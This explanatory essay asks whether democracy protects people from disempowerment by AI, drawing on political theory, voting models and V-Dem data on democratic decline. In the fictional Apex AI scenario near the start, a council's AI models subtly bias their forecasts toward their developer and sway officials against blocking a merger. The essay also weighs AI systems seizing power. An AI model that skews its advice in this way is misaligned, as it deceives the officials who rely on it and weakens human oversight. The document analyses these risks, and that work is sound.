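# Whether democracy protects people from disempowerment by AI, and how political power is distributed among AI developers

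## What is disempowerment by AI, and who could lose power to whom?

Disempowerment by AI is a lasting loss, caused by artificial intelligence, of most people's ability to influence the decisions that shape their lives. States, armies and companies all depend on human work today, which gives ordinary people some power over whoever is in charge. AI that can do most of that work would weaken this power. Disempowerment differs from unemployment, since someone can lose a job and keep a say in politics, or live comfortably and have no say.

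The usual reassurance about disempowerment by AI is that democracy will protect people, because a vote counts the same whatever the voter earns and a judge can rule for a plaintiff who has never produced anything. How much democracy protects them depends on what they would lose and who would gain it, and writers use "power" to mean several different things when they discuss either question.

### Power to and power over

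In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2024) distinguishes two kinds of power. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, which savings in a bank can provide. Power-over is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, such as the authority to have a neighbour arrested. Power-over can be benign. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who picks the positions and sets the training, with the team's consent and for the team's good. Power-over counts as domination only when it is illegitimate, but it then counts even if nobody uses it. Any government has vast power over its citizens, and elections and courts are meant to keep that power legitimate.

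The distinction matters because AI systems could gain power without people losing it. As Bales points out, domination always has a victim, but one party can gain power-to without another losing it. A researcher who cures cancer gets rich and leaves everyone else more able to live as they like. The standard reason for expecting AI systems to acquire power concerns power-to. Money and technology help with almost any goal, so a system that pursues almost any goal has a reason to get them. Human disempowerment requires a further step, such as the system taking scarce resources that people were using, or bringing people under its control so that they can't switch it off.

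The gap between gaining power and disempowering others is just as wide when the party gaining power is human. An AI company that doubles its revenue has more power-to, but no one has yet lost the right to vote as a result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts such an outcome has to explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

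Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* follows the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. It calls power concentration extreme when AI lets a small group acquire such power, the group severely disempowers a majority, and the new order reinforces itself until nobody can contest or reverse it. Elections, courts and legislatures mainly affect whether people can still contest or reverse that order.

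### To whom could people lose power?

A political leader could use AI to take power from citizens. Today, a president who loses an election and refuses to leave office needs officers to control the streets and officials to keep the payroll running, and the attempt fails if enough of them won't cooperate. Stead and Hobbs observe that heads of state have historically had to rely on such supporters, and that loyal AI systems could replace them. An AI-enabled coup is a seizure of power by a small group that relies on advanced AI instead of human supporters. After one, citizens could no longer vote the president out or hope that soldiers would refuse to fire.

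Power could also go to the leaders of an AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional firm called Apex AI. In 2029 Apex has a model that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under one council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 the president wants to block a merger that would give Apex and a rival 60% of the computing power behind US AI systems. The council's models, which are biased toward Apex's interests too subtly for anyone with weaker models to detect, forecast that blocking the merger would cause economic collapse,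 and the proposal is dropped.

Elections still take place in that story, but citizens could no longer elect anyone able to stop the company. They would also have trouble finding out that it needed stopping, because their AI advisers usually come from one of the two merging firms.

Power could also pass to AI systems that nobody controls. For example, a woman's disability payment might stop after one AI system decides her claim under a rule drafted by another. A third system hears her appeal. Her member of parliament asks the minister, who asks the ministry's AI adviser what the law is. Each system works as its buyers intended. The woman can still vote, but she can no longer find a person with both the authority and the understanding to change the decision. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could drift into this sort of condition, without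 anyone plotting it, because AI administration is cheaper and faster.

Bales considers a more violent route, in which AI systems seize power to pursue their own goals, but is fairly cautious about it. Power over people is useful to such a system only while their labour is worth taking or they pose a threat. A very capable system might need nothing from people and face no threat from them. Even for a less capable system, trade may take fewer resources than force. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes would require extremely strong AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

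Those doubts don't apply to the disability claim, which involves no AI system pursuing a goal. The systems in that claim arguably haven't even gained power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if no AI gains it.

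In practice, the groups that could gain power overlap. The Apex council mixes officials with executives, and a leader whose advisers are all machines may have less control than it seems. Terms that separate these cases too sharply can mislead. Bales reserves "disenfranchisement" for the case in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over civilisation, so a world under one human dictator wouldn't qualify, even though everyone else in it might have just as little say. For a question about democracy, it is more useful to define disempowerment broadly, as most people losing power, whoever or whatever gains it.

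### How much people lose, and how fast

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live well but have little control over society. Wages shrink toward nothing as a share of the economy, but people receive income from investments or state payments. Crime is low, public services work, and people still vote, though their votes have less and less effect. One of their comparisons is with Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures now have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence in the states where they exist.

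In absolute disempowerment, people can't secure their basic needs. AI-driven businesses outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, so people can't afford necessities even though economic statistics show rapid growth. People may also lose basic freedoms, under laws that no human can follow without help from AI.

80,000 Hours grants that people without political power might live in far better material conditions than the very richest do today, but doesn't find the thought especially compelling, since the comfort would last only as long as the powerful chose to allow it. That dependence is domination in the sense above, even while the powerful are generous. It also means that relative disempowerment could become absolute, with nobody able to object.

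Power is already distributed unequally. 80,000 Hours counts almost six billion people in countries without free and fair elections. But it also notes that no country accounts for more than a quarter of world output and no company for as much as 1%, so a good deal of power is still dispersed and could be lost.

Disempowerment can be sudden or gradual. A sudden seizure of power, such as a coup, happens at a specific time, and soldiers and judges have an order to disobey and can point to the law it breaks. Gradual disempowerment happens step by step as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Each step may be lawful and even popular, which leaves courts very little to strike down. Gradual disempowerment can still be deliberate, as when a leader sets out to weaken a legislature over ten years. It can also happen quickly. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that AI would speed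 up events so much that elections every few years have little influence on them.

### Formal rights and citizen leverage

Which of these losses democracy could prevent depends partly on how democracy is defined. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the definitions used to classify states by the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which produces the largest global dataset on democracy. In an electoral democracy, voters choose their leaders in free, fair and recurring elections with universal suffrage, and parties, speech and the press are free enough for real competition. A liberal democracy also has courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, and equal civil liberties under the law.

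Autocracies don't meet the electoral standard for democracy. An electoral autocracy holds multiparty elections without the freedoms that would make them fair, while in a closed autocracy, voters don't choose the chief executive in a multiparty election. Backsliding is a substantial decline in a democracy's institutions. V-Dem's term, autocratization, also covers autocracies that become harsher.

The categories are coarse. According to Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data*, Switzerland counts as a liberal democracy from 1849, though women there could not vote until 1971, and Zambia once moved from autocracy to democracy because its score rose from 0.49 to above the 0.5 cut-off.

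V-Dem's definition requires elected officials to hold political power in fact, and that requirement matters more here than the cut-offs. A country with flawless elections would therefore not count as an electoral democracy if its ministers only signed off on decisions made by a company or an AI system, though the experts who score countries might take years to notice.

V-Dem mostly measures formal rights and the things that protect them, such as the vote, access to a court and free speech. Citizens also influence a state through citizen leverage, the pressure they can exert because the state and its elites need their work, taxes, military service or compliance. A bus driver who dislikes the mayor can vote for someone else, and she can also join the other drivers in stopping the buses. Her vote counts as much as a pensioner's and would count the same if the buses drove themselves, but a strike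 would then have no effect. Kulveit and colleagues draw a similar line between explicit influence, such as voting, and the implicit influence that comes from a system's dependence on people. Stead and Hobbs call the loss of that dependence "human redundancy".

The dispute about democracy and AI is largely over whether formal rights can survive if citizens lose their leverage over the state. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on how to tell AI agents apart and assign liability for what they do, is hopeful. It answers the objection that its proposal would hasten gradual disempowerment by arguing that the remedies are largely political: "Humans will retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI." Kulveit and colleagues doubt this. They think elections could continue but matter less and less, because a state that no longer needs its citizens' labour, taxes or military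 service has less reason to heed them.

80,000 Hours says that strikes and uprisings would be ineffective if the economy and the army were fully automated, but that voters, the press and civil society hold power now and will try very hard to keep it if they can tell what is happening. Much of the disagreement about whether democracy protects people depends on why those who control armed forces and budgets obey courts and election results. Automation may change little if they obey because of law and habit, but it could change nearly everything if they obey because the country would otherwise stop functioning.

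### Where AI developers come in

The political power of AI developers matters here because their leaders could come to hold concentrated power, as in the Apex story, and because they help shape the rules that would restrain them. Stead and Hobbs list corporate capture of governance bodies among the routes to political disempowerment, and warn that whoever controls AI infrastructure that governments can't do without could dictate terms and resist regulation. If elections and legislatures are the safeguard, a company that can sway them has weakened that safeguard without breaking any law. So it matters how much these companies influence government decisions, and whether one company has most of that influence or several keep each other in check.

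AI companies initially decide what their chatbots will do for users who want more power, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies that touch on this. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models with requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone else, rising to 41.3% when the loser would be a whole society. Across all the power-shifting requests, the average refusal rate ranged from 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the strictest. The requests didn't specify any methods, so the results don't show how useful the help would be to a real plotter, but whether a plotter gets help evidently depends a good deal on whose model they use.

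Tighter government control of AI developers, which seems like the natural remedy, also moves power toward the government. 80,000 Hours warns that more oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for government officials to do so.

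## Why might democratic institutions protect people?

Giving a government more control over AI developers is dangerous mainly when citizens can't control the government. People who trust democracy to prevent disempowerment think that citizens can, and that AI won't change this. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every adult citizen has one vote, whatever she earns or produces.
2. Most voters will want a share of the wealth that AI creates and a say over how companies and officials use it.
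3. An elected government can give them both, because it can tax companies, regulate them and send the police if they refuse.
4. Elections, courts and legislatures divide power, so nobody in office can keep control after voters have turned against them.

If all this is true, people whose work AI replaces would lose their wages but still have a way to get an income and influence decisions, even if they were no longer useful to anyone.

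*How to Count AIs* defends "A-corps", a proposed type of company that people would own and AI systems would run. Without A-corps, the paper argues, there is a good chance that the profits from automation would go to the few companies that own the technology. A-corps might come to hold much of the economy, but democratic governments could still protect people. A government could tax what A-corps own and pay the money to people who lost their jobs, or to everyone. Such taxes might do less damage than taxes on wages, because people work less when their pay is taxed more, while an AI system may have no use for leisure. Voters could also ban AI from critical sectors, let an A-corp grow only as fast as its record of trustworthiness allows, or require varied training methods so that AI systems don't all end up with the same goals.

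Voters could do any of these things, but further argument is needed to show that they would, and that the people with the money and the weapons would comply.

### Democracy as a way of dispersing power

In *Democracy and the Dispersion of Power*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg defends the idea that democracy stops anyone from keeping control. He accepts that voters are often ignorant and biased, and that elections are a crude way of holding politicians to account. He argues that democracy is still the least dangerous system available, because a class, a clique or a single ruler is less likely to capture it, and because citizens can recover more quickly if someone does.

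Bagg compares democracy with a system that some admirers of China's government recommend, in which officials select other officials on merit. Leaders in such a system choose their own successors, so their blind spots pass to the next generation, and anyone who loses out can only hope that the powerful will give something up. Scientists also choose their successors, but they are spread across many institutions, and a dissenter can usually find a job at one of them. A ministry in a democracy is as centralised as any other bureaucracy, but voters can replace the people at the top. The danger comes from combining central control with leaders who choose their own successors, as would happen if a council of officials and AI executives ran a country's AI development and filled its own vacancies.

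Bagg argues that the vote matters because it guarantees everyone a small "quantum of power". It gives people with almost no other resources at least a slight chance of using the state to redistribute power in their favour. Poor people have sometimes forced concessions without elections, as the Roman plebeians did by walking out of the city, but such revolts are rare, hard to organise and dangerous. Regular elections put politicians under a permanent threat, so much of their effect is invisible because it consists of things politicians never try for fear of losing office.

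In Bagg's account, the vote depends on other forms of citizen leverage. Removing a leader requires soldiers, police and judges to cooperate with the majority's decision, and politicians give less attention to citizens who have no money to withdraw and no friends in office. AI could weaken several of these forms of leverage. By Bagg's reasoning, people who lost them would still have the vote but would get less from it.

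In a later book, *The Dispersion of Power*, Bagg (2024) makes the fairly modest claim that elections prevent the most extreme forms of tyranny. A largely admiring review, *Avoiding capture*, objects that the book deals almost exclusively with domination by the very wealthy. That focus is useful if the owners of AI companies gain power, but less so if power goes to a president or to AI systems that nobody controls.

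### What a majority would vote for

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) developed economists' standard model of how majorities vote on taxes in order to explain why governments had grown. In the model, the government takes the same fraction of everyone's earnings and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. Someone who earns less than average can gain from this, and the less she earns, the higher the tax rate she prefers. But voters know that taxes make people work less, so even the poorest don't want a rate of 100%.

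The voter with the median income decides the outcome, because half the electorate is richer than she is and half is poorer. She and everyone richer will vote against a candidate who proposes a higher tax than she wants, and she and everyone poorer will vote against one who proposes a lower tax. A few very high incomes usually pull the average above the median, so she usually wants some redistribution.

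Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, use a simpler version that makes the arithmetic easy. Let m be the median income, M the mean income and t the tax rate. Suppose that taxation wastes a share t²/2 of all income, so the waste is small at low rates and grows quickly. Everyone then receives a transfer of (t − t²/2)M, and the median voter ends up with:

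(1 − t)m + (t − t²/2)M

A slightly higher tax costs her in proportion to m and raises her transfer in proportion to (1 − t)M. She wants the tax to rise until the extra cost equals the extra transfer, which happens at t = 1 − m/M.

If the median income is 40 and the mean is 60, the median voter chooses a tax of 33% and ends up with 43.3. If AI then halves her pay to 20 and doubles the mean to 120, she chooses 83% and ends up with 61.7, so her living standard rises by over 40%. Putting her chosen rate back into the formula gives M/2 + m²/(2M), where m is the median income and M is the mean, so even a median voter who earned nothing would get half the mean income.

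This is about as good a result as someone who trusts democracy could hope for, but it is much worse for the owners of AI. For example, an owner who made 600 before AI kept 416.7 after taxes and transfers. If AI doubles the owner's income to 1,200, the new tax leaves only 258.3. Escaping majority rule would then be worth 942 to this owner, up from 183 before AI.

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of "captured democracy", a rich elite can resist redistribution by controlling politics at some cost, for instance by lobbying, supporting armed groups or taking over local law enforcement. This is worthwhile for the elite whenever it costs less than the redistribution would. With AI, the tax that gives the majority a large gain in the voting model would also cost owners much more, so they would have reason to spend far more on politics, whether on lobbying or on campaigns like those that AI companies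 funded in 2026.

The model also leaves out capital. Everyone in Meltzer and Richard's economy lives on wages or transfers, but much of the income from AI would go to people who own shares and data centres. In *Inequality and the Size of Government*, Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro (2017) note that data often contradict the prediction that unequal countries have larger governments. They argue that the prediction holds for inequality in what people's work produces, but greater inequality in capital income leads to a smaller government when capital is hard to tax.

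Even modest tax avoidance can leave the median voter worse off than before AI. Suppose that owners can move their money abroad, and that this doubles the waste from taxation to t². With a median income of 20 and a mean of 120, the median voter now chooses a tax of 42% and ends up with 40.8. That is slightly less than the 43.3 she had before AI, even though the country has become twice as rich. Waste could also be lower than in the original example, if AI systems keep working whatever the tax. A lot therefore depends on whether governments can find and tax the profits from AI, and equal voting rights don't guarantee that they can.

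Majority rule also protects people in the middle better than people at the bottom. Acemoglu and colleagues compare two societies with an average income of 4. In the first, a third of the people earn 2, a third earn 3 and a third earn 7. The median voter earns less than the average, and if a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of total income, she would choose a tax of 25%. In the second, the three groups earn 0, 4 and 8. The median voter earns the average, so she chooses no tax, and a third of the population gets nothing. If AI destroyed the jobs of a large minority but didn't affect the median worker, the people who lost their jobs would not have enough votes to win redistribution on their own.

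### Retired people as a test

Voters support people who earn nothing. Retired people, for example, do little paid work and can't threaten to strike, but in rich democracies they receive large public pensions and a good deal of publicly funded health care. This is hard to explain if governments treat people well only when they are economically useful.

Counting votes is an easy way to explain why democratic institutions might protect people. Meltzer and Richard observe that the growth of public pensions added voters who gain from taxes on wages without paying them, and compare the effect to extending the vote to poorer people. They also note that retired people with property may want high taxes on wages but low taxes on capital. If AI moved most income from wages to capital, these pensioners could vote with the owners of capital.

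The usual reply is that retired people still have economic ties. They worked for decades, and many feel that they paid for their pensions. They have working children, who would have to support them if the state didn't. Workers also expect to retire one day, so a 40-year-old who votes for generous pensions is partly voting for herself. None of this would be true of a permanent class of people whom AI had made redundant from birth.

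The reply is strong, but the expectation of joining the group could also help democracy protect people for a while. A worker who thinks AI will take her job in five years has the same selfish reason to support people who have already lost theirs. This could produce a large welfare state before most people needed it, if job losses were widespread and people saw them coming.

The success of pensioners is good evidence that an individual voter can do well without leverage of her own, but weak evidence that an entire electorate can. Pensioners are a minority, and the citizens who keep their country running still have leverage. Oil-rich states, whose governments need much less from their people, are a closer comparison for a country where hardly anyone works.

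### How people have fared in democracies

The history of famines suggests that democratic institutions protect people who have little economic power. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. Millions died in the Bengal famine of 1943, under British rule, and India has had no famine on that scale since it became an independent democracy. In China, famine killed tens of millions of people between 1958 and 1961, when there were no opposition parties or independent newspapers to force the government to change course. Sen argued that elected rulers have a reason to prevent famines because they can lose office over one, even though they wouldn't go hungry themselves.

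Sen argued that the food supply wasn't exceptionally low during the Bengal famine of 1943, and that many of those who died were rural labourers whose wages no longer bought enough to eat. People can starve even when food is available if their work loses its value, and absolute disempowerment by AI would work in much the same way. Famine victims are usually a small minority who couldn't vote out a government by themselves, so they depend on newspapers and opposition politicians to make other voters care.

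That explains why, as Sen also pointed out, Indian democracy has done far worse at preventing everyday undernourishment than at preventing famine. Chronic hunger rarely makes the front page. Gradual disempowerment would probably be more like chronic hunger, with no single moment when a minister would have to resign.

The evidence on redistribution more generally is mixed. Acemoglu and colleagues studied what happened when countries became democracies, using data on 184 countries from 1960 (or independence, if later) to 2010. In the long run, democracy was associated with a rise of about 16% in tax revenue as a share of GDP, so a state collecting 20% of GDP would end up collecting about 23%. More children also went to secondary school. But the researchers found no robust effect on inequality. It fell on some measures but not on others, which they suspect is partly because the data are poor.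 They present the results as correlations and don't claim to have isolated the effect of democracy.

They suggest several reasons why governments might tax more without making incomes more equal. The middle class may vote the money to itself. Democracy can also open opportunities that increase inequality, as in South Africa, where the end of apartheid let some black workers into well-paid jobs while others stayed poor. Such inequality is hardly a sign of disempowerment. The same economists found that countries that became democratic had 20% higher GDP over the following 25 years, according to *Democracy, Inequality, and Economic Development* (2016), a summary from CDEP, a Columbia University research centre.

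Acemoglu and colleagues also suggest a more worrying explanation, that landowners had partly captured some new democracies, because inequality tended to rise after democratisation in countries where a few people owned most of the land. In Maharashtra, in western India, other researchers found that policy favoured landlords and hurt the poor where the traditional landowning caste was powerful, because landlords controlled how their workers voted. Computing power differs from farmland, and an AI company with few employees can't control many votes this way. Still, democracy seems to have done least to reduce inequality in the countries where ownership was most concentrated.

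### Do governments answer mainly to the rich?

Some political scientists think the protective argument fails even in rich, long-established democracies, because elected governments there don't do what most voters want. The most famous evidence comes from Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among Americans at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which powerful interest groups were for or against the change. Then they checked whether the government made the change within four years.

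The views of average citizens predicted policy quite well on their own, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put average citizens, affluent people and interest groups into one model, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient was 0.76 for affluent people and 0.56 for interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have "little or no independent influence" on policy.

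Average citizens can lack independent influence and still often get their way, because, as Gilens and Page acknowledge, they often want the same things as affluent Americans. Gilens and Page also concede that people at the 90th income percentile, with a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, are neither very rich nor very elite. The three influences together explained only about 7% of the variation in whether policies changed.

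Critics have focused on how rarely the groups disagree. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When Do the Rich Win*, found that the rich and the middle class agreed on more than 90% of policies, and that the rich won only 53% of the disagreements. Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), calculated that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented the middle class and ignored the affluent. Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, replied that democracy requires more than people getting what they want when richer people happen to want it too.

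A more recent criticism concerns the statistics. To separate the groups' influence, Gilens had also looked only at policies on which their support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this sensible-looking step produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. Four invented policies show how:

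| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 35% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 45% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 35% |

The affluent favor policies A and B more than the poor do, and the poor favor C and D more than the affluent do. Within each pair, more support from the poor goes with a higher chance of adoption. But across all four policies, support among the poor is unrelated to adoption, while support among the affluent is still related to it, so the poor seem to have no influence.

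Enns finds a pattern like this in Gilens's real data, and concludes that the data don't show politicians ignoring the poor or the middle class. They don't show politicians listening to these groups either, because a government that listened only to the affluent could produce exactly the numbers in the table, where the chance of adoption is always half of affluent support plus ten points. Enns accepts that the data can't establish which income group politicians respond to. But he finds that policy follows what the public as a whole wants, even after he accounts for interest groups.

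In a blog post, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether the affluent have an advantage after all, since policies with the same level of support are more likely to pass if the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns answered that politicians don't have the data to track such differences between groups, and that something else must explain the pattern, though he doesn't know what. That answer seems incomplete, because politicians could favour the affluent without seeing a poll, simply by spending more time with them.

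Neither side has measured the influence of the very wealthy, who matter most for AI. Enns points out that two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the 90th percentile of household income. Gilens and Page treat the views of such households as a rough guide to those of the truly wealthy. Enns thinks they can't be used that way, though he suspects that the super-rich do have undue influence. Gelman agrees that influence probably rises steeply near the top, but notes that Andrew Cuomo lost New York's mayoral election despite having wealthy backers.

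So the claim that ordinary Americans have no political influence is much weaker than its fame suggests, but nobody has shown that they have as much influence as the owners of large companies. The difference in influence mattered less while the middle class and the affluent agreed on nearly everything. They might agree less if some people lived on shares in AI companies and others on government payments. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, warn of a vicious circle in which AI makes incomes more unequal, the rich gain political influence, and a weakened democracy becomes less able to reduce the inequality. They think governments can still prevent this by steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, and by limiting the influence of money on politics. Both would be easier before the owners of AI companies have much more to lose.

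## How far has democracy spread, and is it now in retreat?

Democratic institutions can protect people from AI only where those institutions exist. Nord and colleagues estimate that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. The other 26% have some protection, but it will help them only if their countries are still democracies when AI can do most human work. Estimates of how likely that is depend on how much weight one gives to two centuries of democratic growth and how much to the decline of the past fifteen years.

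### Two hundred years out of five thousand

States have existed for about 5,000 years, and until recently kings, priests and emperors ruled nearly all of them. In Athens, the most famous exception, male citizens voted on laws and held office for most of two centuries, until Macedon ended the system in 322 BC. Women, slaves and resident foreigners could do neither. Other small states had elected councils or assemblies, but tended to lose them when they expanded or a bigger neighbour took over.

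Democracy began to spread around 1800, slowly at first. According to the political scientist Adam Przeworski, governments practically never lost elections in the early nineteenth century, but lost about a third of them in the 2000s. Samuel Huntington, who popularised the idea that democracy advances in waves, counted 29 democracies in the early 1920s, using a lenient standard that required only half of adult men to have the vote. Coups, fascism and German conquest cut the number to 12 by 1942. A second wave followed the Second World War, then partly reversed as soldiers took power in much of Latin America.

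The third wave began in April 1974, when Portuguese army officers overthrew a dictatorship that had lasted over forty years. Greece and Spain followed, then much of Latin America and East Asia, and after 1989 eastern Europe and many African countries. In V-Dem's data, 73 countries were becoming more democratic in 1992. The number of democracies rose from 36 in 1975 to 95 in 2016, and has since fallen to 87.

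Base rates give a reason to doubt that this growth will last. Democracy has been common for roughly 4% of the history of states, and other social trends, such as Athenian democracy and European witch-hunting, have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed. Witch-hunting took off in the sixteenth century and had almost died out by the early eighteenth. The dates alone give little reason to be confident that democracy will still be common in a thousand years.

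The weakness of this argument is that it relies on a few striking examples. Such examples would be just as easy to find if one long trend in twenty reversed as if nineteen did. Christianity, Islam and the state have all lasted much longer than two centuries without reversing. To estimate properly how often long trends reverse, someone would have to pick several well-documented periods, list every trend that historians of those periods thought worth mentioning, and count how many survived. A list for the late Roman Empire would include the spread of Christianity, which lasted, and the cult of the sun god Sol Invictus, which didn't. Even a careful list might make trends look more durable than they are, because historians probably overlook many that died out.

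A crude rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott estimates how long something will last from its age alone. If there is nothing special about the present moment, something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + F) of lasting at least F more. A 200-year-old trend therefore has only a one in six chance of lasting another thousand years, but a 91% chance of lasting another twenty. So the base-rate argument is a good reason for pessimism about the year 3000 but not about the 2040s, unless automation removes whatever allowed democracy to spread.

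### How V-Dem scores a country

Claims that democracy is now in retreat mostly rest on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. V-Dem recruits experts on each country, typically five to ten for each question, and asks them about fairly narrow matters, such as how much the government censors the press or whether officials intimidate voters. The experts answer on a scale with a written description of each point. A statistical model then corrects for experts who are harsher or more lenient than others, and gives less weight to unreliable ones.

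These answers feed into an index of electoral democracy with five parts. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*, explain how V-Dem builds it. Two parts, the share of citizens with the vote and whether officials are elected, are largely matters of record. The other three (freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections) each combine between six and nine expert ratings. V-Dem adds the five parts in one version of the index, multiplies them in another, and averages the two. In the multiplied version, a high score on one part can't make up for a complete failure on another, so a country where nobody can vote scores zero even if its press is free.

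The Liberal Democracy Index combines this electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L, which covers how far courts and the legislature constrain the executive and how well the law protects individual liberties. V-Dem's codebook gives the formula:

0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

The exponent shrinks low electoral scores, so an E of 0.5 counts as only a third. A country with an E of 0.8 and an L of 0.9 has an overall score of 0.72. If its leader then gains control over the courts and the legislature, so that L falls to 0.6, the overall score falls to 0.54, even though the quality of its elections has not changed.

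### The retreat in numbers

Nord and colleagues count 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Because 21 countries are too close to the dividing line to classify with confidence, the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95. Liberal democracies have become the rarest type of state. Their number has fallen from 45 in 2009 to 31 now, and they have 7% of the world's people.

The share of people living in any kind of democracy fell from 50% in 2005 to 26% in 2025. Much of the fall comes from India, which has almost 1.5 billion people and is now classed by V-Dem as an electoral autocracy. If India's score were just above the cut-off for democracy, the share would be about 44% instead of 26%.

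The size of the decline also depends on whether the average counts countries equally or weights them by population. An average that counts every country equally has fallen by 10% since its peak in 2012, to its 1995 level. An improvement in the Seychelles offsets an equal decline in the United States in this average. The population-weighted average has fallen by 30% since 2003, to its 1978 level, because the recent declines include India, Indonesia, Mexico, Pakistan and the United States. The countries that have been getting more democratic without first having declined are mostly tiny, with about 40 million people in total.

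Nord and colleagues prefer the population-weighted average because democracy is supposed to be rule by the people, so the number of people who have it matters. That seems right for estimating how many people democracy could protect from AI. The equal-weight average is better for judging how robust democratic institutions are, because each country is a separate test of whether they last.

Nord and colleagues also report that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025 and 18 were becoming more so. They count a country only if its electoral score changes by more than 0.1 in total over several years, which excludes small fluctuations. Only 28 of the 44 declining countries were democracies when their decline began. The other 16, such as Belarus and Afghanistan, were autocracies that became harsher, so their decline is not evidence that democracies are fragile.

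### How elected leaders weaken their checks

Elected leaders now cause most democratic breakdowns, though soldiers still overthrow governments, as they did in Burkina Faso in 2022 and Niger in 2023. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that takeovers by the executive rose from about half of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s to about 90% in more recent years. Nancy Bermeo, another political scientist, calls the usual method executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power one after another.

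Hungary is the standard example of a democracy in retreat. It was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election with enough seats to change the constitution. The new parliament lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out many senior judges at once and let the government influence who replaced them. It also redrew the electoral districts, and owners friendly to the government bought much of the press. According to V-Dem's measure, Hungary was no longer a democracy by 2018, though opposition parties still ran in its elections.

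El Salvador went the same way much faster. President Nayib Bukele's party won control of the legislature and replaced the top judges. The constitution barred presidents from serving two terms in a row, but Bukele won a second term in 2024, and the legislature abolished term limits the next year.

Leaders who weaken democracy usually start with the press. Government censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 countries where V-Dem finds democracy declining, and repression of civil society groups has worsened in 30. About half of the 44 governments have undermined elections, and about half have weakened the courts or the legislature. Peru is one of the exceptions to this pattern. Its legislature has been the aggressor, and the country has had seven presidents since the decline began.

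Executive aggrandizement challenges the idea that leaders can't keep power once voters turn against them. Orbán and Bukele removed checks while they were popular, when few people wanted to use those checks. Each step was also so small or technical, like a pension rule for judges, that it was unlikely to draw mass protests and hardly seemed worth a crisis to stop. AI could speed up this process, but these examples show that leaders can do it with ordinary lawyers and loyal officials.

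### The United States

American democracy is especially important for AI because several of the leading developers are American. Nord and colleagues give the United States a score of 0.79 for 2023 and 0.57 for 2025, roughly its level in 1965. For the first time in over fifty years, they don't classify it as a liberal democracy. Most of the drop came in 2025, the first year of President Trump's second term. That year's fall was the largest in American scores, which go back to 1789. A decline of that size took more than four years under Orbán in Hungary and about a decade under Narendra Modi in India.

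The score for legislative constraints fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61 in 2025, a loss of 29%, which V-Dem rounds up to a third. Experts rated oversight of the executive at 3.2 out of 4 in 2023 and at 1.4 in 2025. That year Congress passed 49 laws, nearly all on minor matters, while Trump signed 225 executive orders. The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had approved, and Trump fired the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. Judicial constraints fell less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73, its lowest score since the end of the Second World War.

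The electoral parts of the score were stable, but this offers little reassurance because V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in years when a country holds a national one. The 2025 figures repeat their assessment of the 2024 election, which they considered free and fair. The first new evidence comes from the November 2026 midterms. Before then, the Justice Department had sued 24 states that refused to hand over their voter lists and other election records, and federal courts had blocked many parts of a Trump order that sought to require proof of citizenship to register to vote.

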